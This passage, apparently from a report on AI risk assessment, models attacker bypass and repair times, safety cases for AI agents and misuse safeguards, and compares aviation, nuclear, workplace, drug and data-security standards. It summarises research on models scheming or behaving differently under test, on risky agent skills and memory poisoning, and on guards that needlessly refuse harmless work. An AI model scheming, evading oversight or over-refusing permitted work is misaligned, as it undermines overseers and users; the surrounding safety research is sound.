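If the attacker takes seven hours to find a bypass (A) and the company takes 24 hours to repair it (R), the attacker has a working bypass 77% of the time. If the company reduces R to one hour, the share falls to 12.5%. But if A is only ten minutes, the share is 86% even with a one-hour repair. The company therefore needs both a slow search and a quick repair, and a report that gives only the hours to the first bypass omits the repair time needed to calculate the share.

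Some flaws can be repaired quickly. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) summarises OpenAI's account of fixing flaws within one business day of their being reported, after testers had demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. The formula must also include the time before anyone reports the flaw, which may be much longer when an attacker keeps it secret. It also assumes that each repair forces the attacker to start over. According to Penligent, after OpenAI repaired the bypasses reported before the launch of GPT-5.6, the Institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

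Developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Even if a model stays on the company's servers, a repair cannot take back weapon instructions that someone already has. In such cases, delay is useful because it gives other people time to act before the first attacker succeeds. UK AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can prepare for an ability before criminals can easily use it. Seven hours of one expert's time is far too short to provide that buffer by itself, but the same safeguard may hold off most would-be attackers for much longer if they are much less skilled than the Institute's experts.

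## How does evidence become a decision to deploy?

Before a company switches a system on, someone has to work out what loss to expect, given evidence such as a seven-hour search for a bypass or a 17% miss rate, and decide whether that loss is acceptable. Engineers in several safety-critical industries set out this reasoning in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a British defence standard under which each safety case covers a specific application in a specific environment. A language model therefore can't have one safety case for every use, and the wholesaler needs one for its own agent, inbox and database.

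### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a process in which a writer sends the case to a red team, which tries to find fault with it. If the case survives, it goes to a decision-maker, who may still send it back.

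The red team looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the wind may be rougher higher up.

The wholesaler's top claim might be that, over the next six months, the agent's errors will cost no more than $15,000 a month on average and no customer record will be lost for good. A short case for it could have four sub-claims:

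| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong edits and wrong deletions are the only serious dangers | A review of the agent's permissions and of 40 past incidents | The agent can also email the customer list to a stranger |
| The errors that the AI judge misses cost at most $15,000 a month | A miss rate of 17% (range 9% to 30%), with 100 harmful actions a month at $500 each | The miss rate comes from coding work, not from a wholesaler's office |
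| No deletion runs without an employee's approval | The proof about the gate | The agent finds a database password in a file |
| Employees reject wrong deletions | Written instructions to staff | Paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands |

The last sub-claim is the weakest link. Instructions show what employees ought to do, and the best available evidence suggests that they won't do it. Strong evidence elsewhere can't make up for this, because the argument needs all four sub-claims:

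1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ chance that every sub-claim is true ≤ chance that the weakest one is true

Suppose the manager is 95% sure of each of the first three and 50% sure of the fourth. The chance that all four are true is then between 35% and 50%, however good the proof about the gate is.

The company could replace the last two sub-claims with a single one, that staff can restore any deleted record from backup within a day. If monthly trials make the manager 95% sure of that, the chance that all three remaining sub-claims are true is between 85% and 95%. The gate and the employee's approval stay in place, but the argument no longer relies on them. A backup can't recall the emailed customer list, so the company could address that problem by limiting the agent to known addresses. In both cases the company answers the defeater by changing the system, because rewording the document wouldn't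 protect anyone.

### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Safety cases for general-purpose models are harder to write, because the developer doesn't know who will misuse the model or how. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through one for a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a project that takes the novice more than two weeks.

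The developer begins by estimating the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Paid testers then try to get them answered, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has gotten answered against the time spent. During this exercise, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them but leaves their accounts open, since bans would leave them little time to look for bypasses. For each of these bans, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures by trying to get around the identity checks.

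Next, experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they are willing to persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. They estimate the chance of success twice, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with an unprotected one. For each world:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average allows for the fact that some people persist much longer than others. To find the chance of success with the protected assistant, the developer assumes that people make the same requests in the same order but lose time on each:

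chance after (work + evasion) time, protected = chance after the work time alone, unprotected

The uplift that the safeguards fail to prevent is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The developer may release the assistant if this uplift stays below a limit set beforehand.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 100 people a year attempt a type of cyberattack that causes $10 million of damage when it succeeds. With an unprotected assistant, each would make 20 harmful requests a month. Testers find that evading the safeguards to get 20 requests answered takes three months, and that getting 80 answered takes eight months rather than twelve, because some bypasses work more than once. Someone willing to spend four months therefore gets only as much help as an unprotected assistant would give in one month, and someone willing to spend a year gets four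 months' worth.

| Time the person will spend | Share of people | Success with no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 4% | 20% | 6% |

The expected number of successful attacks is 0.45 a year with no assistant, 3.2 with an unprotected one and 0.55 with a protected one. The unprotected assistant would add $27.5 million a year to the expected damage, and the protected one would add $1 million. If the limit on added damage is $2 million a year, the developer can deploy the protected assistant.

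All of the remaining $1 million comes from the most persistent 5%. Nobody can measure that share in a laboratory, so it is probably the least certain number in the table. If it is 1%, with the difference added to the people who give up after a month, the same safeguards allow $200,000 of added damage. If it is 20%, they allow $4 million, twice the limit.

Other assumptions matter nearly as much. The model holds the number of attempts fixed, but an assistant might encourage more people to try. With 20% more attempts, the added damage rises from $1 million to $2.1 million, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, the expected damage with the assistant and without it. The evasion times also assume that the developer keeps repairing bypasses. If one bypass instead took three months to find and then worked for good, someone with a year to spend would get nine months of unprotected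 work. That might give them a 15% chance of success, and the added damage would be $5.5 million.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a measure of uplift that divides the chance of success with AI by the chance without it. In the invented example, this ratio is 7.1 for the unprotected assistant and 1.2 for the protected one. When the persistent share is 20%, the protected assistant's ratio rises only to 1.4, even though the added damage quadruples. The ratio is useful for comparing how much two systems help, but a decision about losses also requires the number of attempts and the damage from each.

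### Keeping the estimate up to date

Clymer and colleagues expect the estimate to change after release, when many more people start looking for bypasses. The developer in their example therefore keeps paying testers to search, and lets them buy bypasses on the black market as a criminal might. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

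To check whether a month is short enough, they simulated the sudden release of a bypass that defeats every safeguard. With their example numbers, risk took three months to cross the limit because novices still needed time to finish their projects. The argument fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, and they leave those cases as an open problem.

Several of the sub-claims rest on expert assessment alone, including the claim that the harmful requests represent what a novice would ask. The case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. This assumption needs fresh evidence for each new model, particularly now that model outputs often mention that they may be part of a test. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs. Choosing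 pessimistic inputs would protect the public from some of that uncertainty, but they warn that overly pessimistic estimates would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

### Objections from safety engineers

Researchers who work on aircraft, power stations and medical devices have argued that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following much of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most strongly to when developers make the case. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. Most cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, instead try to justify releasing a model that already exists. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are one part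 of the argument for its safety. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include what to leave out of the training data.

In one published template, evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Definitions of harm can also be arbitrary. If a developer counts only losses in the billions as harm, it is unclear whether a wrongly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once the losses grow large enough.

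This criticism applies only partly to the example by Clymer and colleagues, because testing and repair continue after release. But the example starts with a finished model that can already help a criminal, and discusses changes to the training data only in an appendix.

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers remove each hazard where possible, reduce it where not, and record what remains. A named risk owner then accepts the residual risk or has it reduced further. In Britain, the test is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Their proposal depends on older industries having got this right. Habli and colleagues also favour safety cases, but they acknowledge that safety cases can become mere paperwork and that there is little robust evidence that they work as a method of regulation.

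### Six reviewers and a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and an awareness of its own situation. It then cited Gemini's poor results on tests of each ability.

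Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and setting out its structure unusually clearly, but they couldn't tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included any incident costing more than $1 billion. DeepMind also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

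The reviewers also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and the second loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold. But the CrowdStrike failure shows that one bad change can do enormous damage if it passes ordinary checks, so a model with permission to make such changes might need to deceive its overseers only once.

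They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but weak support to the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use. A decision to deploy depends on the broader claim.

DeepMind had listed several defeaters, called them important, and concluded that its case would still hold in the near future. It had not estimated the risk they left or explained why that risk was acceptable, so the reviewers declined to assess either the residual risk or the overall confidence. Their reasoning applies to the wholesaler too. A manager who knows that employees approve deletions without reading them cannot claim 95% confidence in the case without addressing that defeater. Someone has to remove it, or estimate the harm it might cause and explicitly accept that risk.

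The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and didn't know whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than the one its writers meant it to meet.

### Is an imperfect argument better than none?

A developer could reply that it will decide in any case, and that an explicit argument with known gaps is better than an executive's unstated reasoning. Clymer and colleagues say much the same of their uncertain model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that writing out the argument helps to test it. The DeepMind review supports this reply, because outsiders could find the missing definitions only after DeepMind had published its reasoning.

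Critics doubt that writing a safety case makes people think more clearly. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an online survey of expert opinion, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's concern that people who set out to argue that a model is safe will reason towards that answer. Greenblatt would rather have developers report the risks they find. Clymer says in the survey that writing safety cases clarified his own thinking, but he too prefers risk reports as a near-term policy, because they take less work and don't require companies to convince everyone that a model is safe.

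The reply is a persuasive reason to write and publish a safety case, but a much weaker reason to deploy. An explicit argument improves the decision only if someone is free to refuse deployment when the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct case for a frontier system.

### What a deployer can do with a weak case

A company that buys access to a model can't retrain it and seldom sees the developer's evidence, but it can change what it uses the model for. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explored this choice in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. The company requires that the risk of injury be very low and that losses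 from faulty code stay below $10 million.

In a 12-week role-play, four people acted as RobotCorp's safety experts and decision-makers. They first tried to rely on DeepMind's safety case, but found defeaters that they couldn't answer. They then limited the agent to the product development team and added controls to the way the company writes and checks software. They still had no evidence that the new controls worked, so they chose to have RobotCorp pay for better controls and more evidence, and decide on deployment later. The role-play gives no evidence about whether the controls would succeed, but it shows that a deployer has options besides approving or rejecting deployment.

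Barrett and colleagues also worry that a decision-maker may approve a document that an AI system wrote and nobody fully understands. They propose that the decision-maker keep a list of what they don't understand and mark which items the decision depends on. The wholesaler's manager needn't know how the judge's neural network works if tests measure its errors, but does need to know whether those tests included deletions.

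### What false alarms cost

A safeguard that prevents harm can still cost more than it saves. Let q be the share of actions that are harmful, b the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, L the average loss from a harmful action, f the false alarm rate, c the cost of one false alarm, and d the cost of the delay to every action. Then:

net benefit per action = q × b × L − (1 − q) × f × c − d

Harmless actions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a small change in f can matter more than a large change in b. For example, using only the quick first stage of Anthropic's judge instead of the full judge would stop about ten more of the wholesaler's harmful actions each month, worth $5,200, but would block about 800 more harmless ones. If both versions cause the same delay, the first stage alone is the better choice only when a false alarm costs less than about $6.50.

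*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for a guard that protects AI agents against risky skills. Skills are packages of instructions and code that people download to teach an agent a task. The researchers collected 263 risky skills from public marketplaces and tested 15 combinations of agent software and model. Even the safest combination took an unsafe action in about 17% of cases.

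Their guard is itself a skill, containing instructions to look for danger. With passive loading, it sits in a folder and the agent decides whether to open it. With active loading, the agent receives it before starting work. Across the four models they tested with the guard, unsafe actions averaged 34% without it, 31% with passive loading and 18% with active loading. On 40 harmless skills, over-defence (needless refusal or blocking) averaged 1.88% with passive loading and 22.5% with active loading. The 1.88% figure comes from only three refusals in 160 runs, so it is imprecise, but the gap is much too large to be chance.

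The guard raised few false alarms with passive loading partly because it was doing little. An agent that hasn't noticed a danger has no reason to open a guide to dangers. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) found the same problem with a different guard. Attacks on an agent's stored knowledge succeeded 89.2% of the time with no defence, 71.7% when the guard was only installed, and 17.5% when the agent loaded it at the start of each session.

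Whether active loading is worthwhile depends on how common risky skills are. Liu and colleagues' filters flagged 1,799 of 175,891 skills as likely risky, or about 1%. This is only a rough guide to what agents encounter, since people may use some skills far more than others. At a 1% rate, 10,000 uses would include about 100 risky ones. Over those 10,000 uses, active loading would prevent about 13 more unsafe actions than passive loading but block about 2,040 more harmless tasks, or roughly 158 for each unsafe action prevented. If each needless refusal costs $5 of someone's time, active loading is worthwhile only if an unsafe action costs more than about $790.

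The averages obscure large differences between models. With active loading, Gemini 3 Flash refused 5% of harmless tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 60%. By the same calculation, the break-even loss is about $120 for Gemini and $3,000 for Haiku. Lower running costs can also be misleading. Haiku processed 43% less text with the guard loaded because it was abandoning harmless work. A company should therefore test a guard with its own model and tasks.

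Many companies try to make false alarms less disruptive by sending doubtful actions to a person. This replaces a refusal with a delay, but it also uses up the reviewer's attention. If the wholesaler's employee reviews everything the full judge flags, about two in three alerts are real, compared with only one in ten if the quick first stage is used alone. Suppose the employee recognises 95% of the harmful actions flagged by the full judge. The first stage alone flags more harmful actions, but if boredom from the longer queue reduces the share the employee recognises to below 84%, fewer will be stopped.

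*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) describes a guard that interrupts the user less often. It can allow an action, narrow it or request a new plan from the agent, and it requires the user's confirmation only for riskier actions. For example, the wholesaler's agent might correct one invoice without asking but need permission to correct 500.

### More evidence for worse outcomes

Comparing average costs works for misfiled invoices, but it is a poor guide to harms that are rare and enormous. Habli and colleagues state the usual principle that a safety argument needs more detail when a system is more critical, more novel or more uncertain. The rule of three shows how quickly the demand for tests can grow:

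clean tests needed ≈ 3 × loss per failure ÷ tolerable expected loss per action

Suppose the wholesaler will tolerate an expected loss of $1 for each deletion the agent makes. If a wrong deletion costs $400, the company needs about 1,200 tests without a failure. If a wrong deletion costs $40,000, it needs about 120,000, which it will never run. A backup that cuts the loss from $40,000 to $400 also cuts the number of tests needed by a factor of 100, so limiting the damage may be much cheaper than proving that it is unlikely.

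Irreversibility also raises the standard, because the company can't rely on learning from mistakes after deployment. If the agent edits invoices, the company could stop it after ten wrong ones, which would cost about $5,000 and give a fair estimate of the error rate. If the agent could send the customer list to a competitor, the company would need the evidence before giving it that ability, because the leak couldn't be undone.

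Testing alone can't rule out the worst harms, so the company must either have other evidence, such as a proof that the action is impossible, or withhold the permission. Barrett and colleagues reach a related conclusion about decisions under great uncertainty. If people can foresee only the next step, they should have the means to recover if it turns out to be a mistake.

### What an honest claim contains

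A supplier who advertises that a judge "blocks 90% of harmful actions" has left out most of what a buyer needs. Gohar and colleagues drew up 16 criteria for recording defeaters from a survey of 46 papers, and several apply equally well to claims about safeguards. They include the assumptions, the setting in which the claim holds, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt a new assessment. For the wholesaler's judge, an honest claim would state:

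- Scope: this version of the judge, with its present instructions, checks edits and deletions that the agent proposes. It does not check the content of emails.
- Threat: it is meant to catch accidents and simple malicious requests. Nobody has tested it against a skilled attacker.
- Baseline: the comparison is with the same agent on the same 40 past incidents, without the judge.
- Measured effect: harmful outcomes fell from 20 to 13. In a separate trial, the judge caught 18 of 20 planted requests, which were probably easier than the real incidents.
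- Uncertainty: the miss rate for requests like the planted ones could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.
- Known failures: the judge once blocked the second half of a two-part correction, and it may allow the agent to replace a record with blanks.
- Withdrawal: the agent loses its power to edit and delete if the judge misses five or more of the 20 requests planted each month, if the supplier changes the model, or if the agent gains a new permission.

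Suppliers are most likely to leave out the last item. The reviewers of DeepMind's case noticed that the company was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. They wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

A company should set the trigger before the agent starts work, while nobody depends on it yet, and check how often chance alone would set off the trigger. If the trigger is five or more misses out of 20 planted requests in a month, a judge that still misses 10% on average would set it off in about one month in 23, and one that has worsened to 30% would do so in about three months out of four.

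## What standards of evidence do other safety-critical fields use?

The wholesaler can set its own limit on losses because it bears most of them. When a product could hurt other people, a regulator or a court usually decides how much evidence is enough. Five established tests differ in who must prove the case, whether a partial improvement counts, and what new evidence can change.

| Field | Who must prove the case | Does a partial improvement count? | Effect of new evidence |
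|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems, US | The manufacturer, before approval | Only if the design then meets the full requirement | Service records can relax cautious assumptions; design changes need a fresh look |
| Advanced nuclear plants, US | The applicant or operator | Yes, but never as the only protection | The operator updates its risk analysis at least every five years |
| Workplace safety, Britain | The employer | Yes, and it is compulsory unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | A new or cheaper precaution can become compulsory |
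| Medicines, US | The drug company, before sale | Yes, if the benefit outweighs the side effects | The regulator can withdraw approval |
| Data security, US | The regulator or the injured person, usually after the harm | Yes, if it costs less than the harm it prevents | A known type of attack makes inaction harder to defend |

### One catastrophe in a billion hours

US rules forbid an airliner design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, meaning two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Every combination of failures that could cause one must be "extremely improbable", which *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's compliance guidance, interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure. Failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people may occur about once in ten million flight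 hours, and those that significantly increase the crew's workload about once in 100,000.

Since a direct test would take billions of hours, engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a main part and its backup both fail, and the backup can fail without anyone noticing. With figures from the FAA's guidance:

1 in 1,000 (backup has already failed) × 1 in a million per hour (main part fails) = 1 in a billion per hour

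If the main part fails ten times as often, the manufacturer must reduce the chance that the backup has already failed to 1 in 10,000, perhaps by having the aircraft check the backup more often. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers must also look for causes that could make both parts fail. Failure rates are also imprecise, and the FAA may accept a result within a factor of three of the target. But it regards meeting the target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

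A complex aircraft computer system can be in too many states for anyone to test them all. For such systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, in which engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more dangerous a malfunction would be, the more rigorous this work must be.

The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign a probability to crew mistakes. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to respond to a warning must verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If it cannot, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

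The FAA exempts evacuation equipment from its numerical probability rule because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation. It instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability.

An aircraft that misses the safety requirement is not approved, even if it is twice as safe as its predecessor. When a manufacturer lacks good data, as with a new kind of system, it builds in extra caution. It can use service records to justify relaxing this later, for example by checking the system less often. Anyone who modifies an approved aircraft must at least assess how the change affects the original safety analysis.

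### Why nuclear regulators kept the layers

Nuclear engineers calculate the risk of an accident by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, follow each one through the plant's protections, and add up the results:

frequency of core damage = sum over all starting events of (frequency of the event × chance that every protection then fails)

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power once every 20 years, its emergency generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its last means of cooling fails one time in 100 when the generators have failed. This sequence would damage the reactor core about once every two million years. The full assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

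Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guidance *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a change to an existing plant may increase risk only slightly, and enough layers and safety margins must remain. The NRC considered and rejected the kind of policy that would let operators remove any layer that such figures show has little effect on total risk, because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. A containment building can hold back radioactive material even when a failure that nobody thought to include in the risk model has damaged the core.

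The guidance describes four layers of protection. The plant should withstand hazards. If something goes wrong, other systems should prevent core damage. If the core is damaged, the containment should hold the radioactive material. If that fails, distance from towns, shelter and evacuation should protect the public. Operators should keep a reasonable balance among these layers and avoid relying too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment. An operator who wants a change must show that its methods and data are good enough for the decision, and must monitor the results afterwards.

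The same argument came up again over Part 53, a new set of licensing rules. Officials believe the rules will speed up and simplify the licensing of advanced reactors, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes them as a voluntary alternative to the older rules. During the consultation, one commenter asked the NRC to delete the whole section on defence in depth. Others wanted to drop the section's ban on relying on a single barrier because, they said, the ban would apply even when a designer had already dealt with the uncertainty.

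The NRC kept both. The older rules provide layers of protection by prescribing particular equipment, but Part 53 gives designers much more freedom. Without an explicit requirement, a company could propose a plant with measures to prevent an accident and none to limit its consequences. The final text in the eCFR bars a safety analysis from relying exclusively on one design feature, human action or programme, "no matter how robust". The NRC added "exclusively" after the consultation, so a part without a backup is acceptable if the plant does not depend on that part alone.

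Another commenter objected that nobody can verify the very low accident frequencies in these analyses, because such accidents are outside human experience. The NRC replied that its categories follow an established method. The objection gives some reason to doubt the estimates, but it also strengthens the case for layered protections, since a plant with several of them depends less on any one estimate.

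Under Part 53, an operator must update its risk analysis at least every five years until the plant closes. It must also notify the NRC within two working days of finding information with significant implications for public safety.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers usually call this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal set out its meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, after the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The court held that a mine owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The 1974 Act likewise requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable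 to do more.

In the form of a calculation, the employer must take the precaution unless:

cost of the precaution > disproportion factor × value of the harm it prevents

The factor is greater than one, but the Act does not fix it. This law does not protect the wholesaler's money, but the example can illustrate the arithmetic. A second AI judge that overlapped with the first would still prevent about $4,500 of harm a month. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour buying it at any price below $4,500 a month. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the company would have to buy it at any price up to $13,500 a month.

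ALARP is therefore unusually favourable to partial safeguards. An employer cannot reject a guard rail just because people sometimes climb over it. The duty also continues after the workplace becomes as safe as its competitors'. If somebody invents a better guard rail, or the price falls, the employer must redo the calculation.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, said that cost cannot justify a risk above a certain level. As a guide, it put the limit at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. If an activity exceeds the limit, its operator must reduce the risk or, except in extraordinary circumstances, stop. The regulator regards a yearly risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. The ALARP ("as low as reasonably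 practicable") principle applies mainly to risks between these levels.

### Medicines and indirect measures

Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug has the effect they claim. In a typical controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, so that chance alone decides which group the sicker patients join. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that does not cure everyone, such as one that reduces deaths from 10% to 8%, if the trial is convincing and the side effects are acceptable.

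Trials that measure survival can take years, so rules from 1992 let the FDA grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious illness if it improves a surrogate, an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, the surrogate might be whether tumours shrink. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. Doctors in the 1980s gave some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on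 the placebo.

Confirmation often comes late. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then had incomplete confirmatory trials. Many of these approvals were recent, but about a third of the 104 had a trial that was past its planned completion date. A drug can also stay approved for years after its confirmatory trial fails. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. A large follow-up trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until 2023. In December 2022, Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and can withdraw a drug more quickly if the trial fails.

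### Reasonable security

Data security law deals with attackers, while the other four tests deal mainly with accidents, wear and disease. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has applied this rule to companies with poor security, and it must prove its case.

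In one such case, hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that the FTC had no authority over its security and had not given fair notice of what the law required. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 2015. It described the test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers the likelihood and size of the harm, and said Wyndham should have recognised the danger at least after the second attack. Being hacked did not automatically make Wyndham liable, but its failure to improve its security was much harder to excuse after repeated attacks.

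Negligence law works in a similar way, except that the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident, and L the size of the loss. For a partial safeguard, P should be the amount by which the safeguard lowers the probability. Unlike ALARP, the formula gives no extra weight to safety.

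A company can be held liable even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. A company with a weak AI safeguard could not defend itself solely by arguing that its competitors' safeguards were equally weak.

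The test's drawback is that it is vague. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring the laboratory LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. "Reasonable" may be clear enough for judging a disaster afterwards, but it gives little guidance to an engineer who has to choose a miss rate beforehand.

### What carries over to AI

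The numerical methods of aviation and nuclear power are the hardest to transfer to AI. Multiplying failure rates makes sense when parts fail by chance, but not when an attacker is looking for a case that every layer misses. Regulators in both fields largely treat deliberate attack separately. The FAA (2024) proposed requiring manufacturers to identify, assess and reduce the danger to aircraft from unauthorised electronic interference. Part 53 does not require design features against attacks by an enemy of the United States, although it provides for security and cybersecurity plans.

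Frequent changes to AI models cause another difficulty. The FAA sometimes lets a manufacturer rely on the record of an earlier system, but the manufacturer must show that the new system is closely similar in design and use. Showing this usually requires all the design data for the earlier system. A company that rents a language model doesn't have access to that data, and the supplier may replace the model within months. An update every five years, as for a reactor, would be far too slow.

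AI has little of the failure data that aircraft engineers use in their calculations. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for frontier AI, because its behaviour is so uncertain and the same input can produce different outputs. They see more promise in a system of safety levels, in which greater dangers require greater reductions in risk. Industry standards would define the levels, as they do for cars.

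Other parts of these standards need no failure statistics. The wholesaler can assume that any single safeguard will fail and check that no catastrophe follows. It can also copy the rule for evacuation equipment by requiring a tested backup of the customer database instead of estimating how often the agent will try to destroy it.

ALARP suits a company that already uses an AI system and is deciding whether to add another safeguard, but it is harder to apply to the worst risks. Feakins and colleagues point out that if an AI system has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, appears to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may deploy once the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. But if the loss is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to any reduction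 in its probability, and the developer could never stop adding safeguards. The test works only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe. The alternative is to set an upper limit on its probability, which again requires the missing statistics.

Medicine offers the closest parallel to current AI testing, because an attack success rate is what medicine calls a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. The test measures how often a model obeys a malicious prompt, while people care about stolen money and injuries. A lower attack success rate may not reduce those harms, for example if a fraudster blocked by an AI judge defrauds people by telephone instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also uses a surrogate, accepting the frequency of core damage as a stand-in for the public's risk of cancer. That substitution is easier to defend because a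 reactor's most dangerous releases normally begin with a damaged core, whereas a blocked attacker can switch to another method.

The wholesaler could test its surrogate with a small trial. If it has 20 branches, it could assign the judge at random to ten of them for six months and compare the two groups' losses from all causes, including telephone fraud. The trial would measure the judge's effect on common losses, but with ten branches in each group it would detect only a large difference. The company could not use this method for a disaster that it must never allow. The delays with accelerated approval suggest that the company should also set the trial's end date before it starts using the judge.

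### Standards that began with poor data

Defenders of numerical targets for AI can reply that the older fields also began with poor data. The FAA traces aviation's famous figure to rough estimates by British regulators during the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one in a million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and shared the permitted risk equally among them:

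1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

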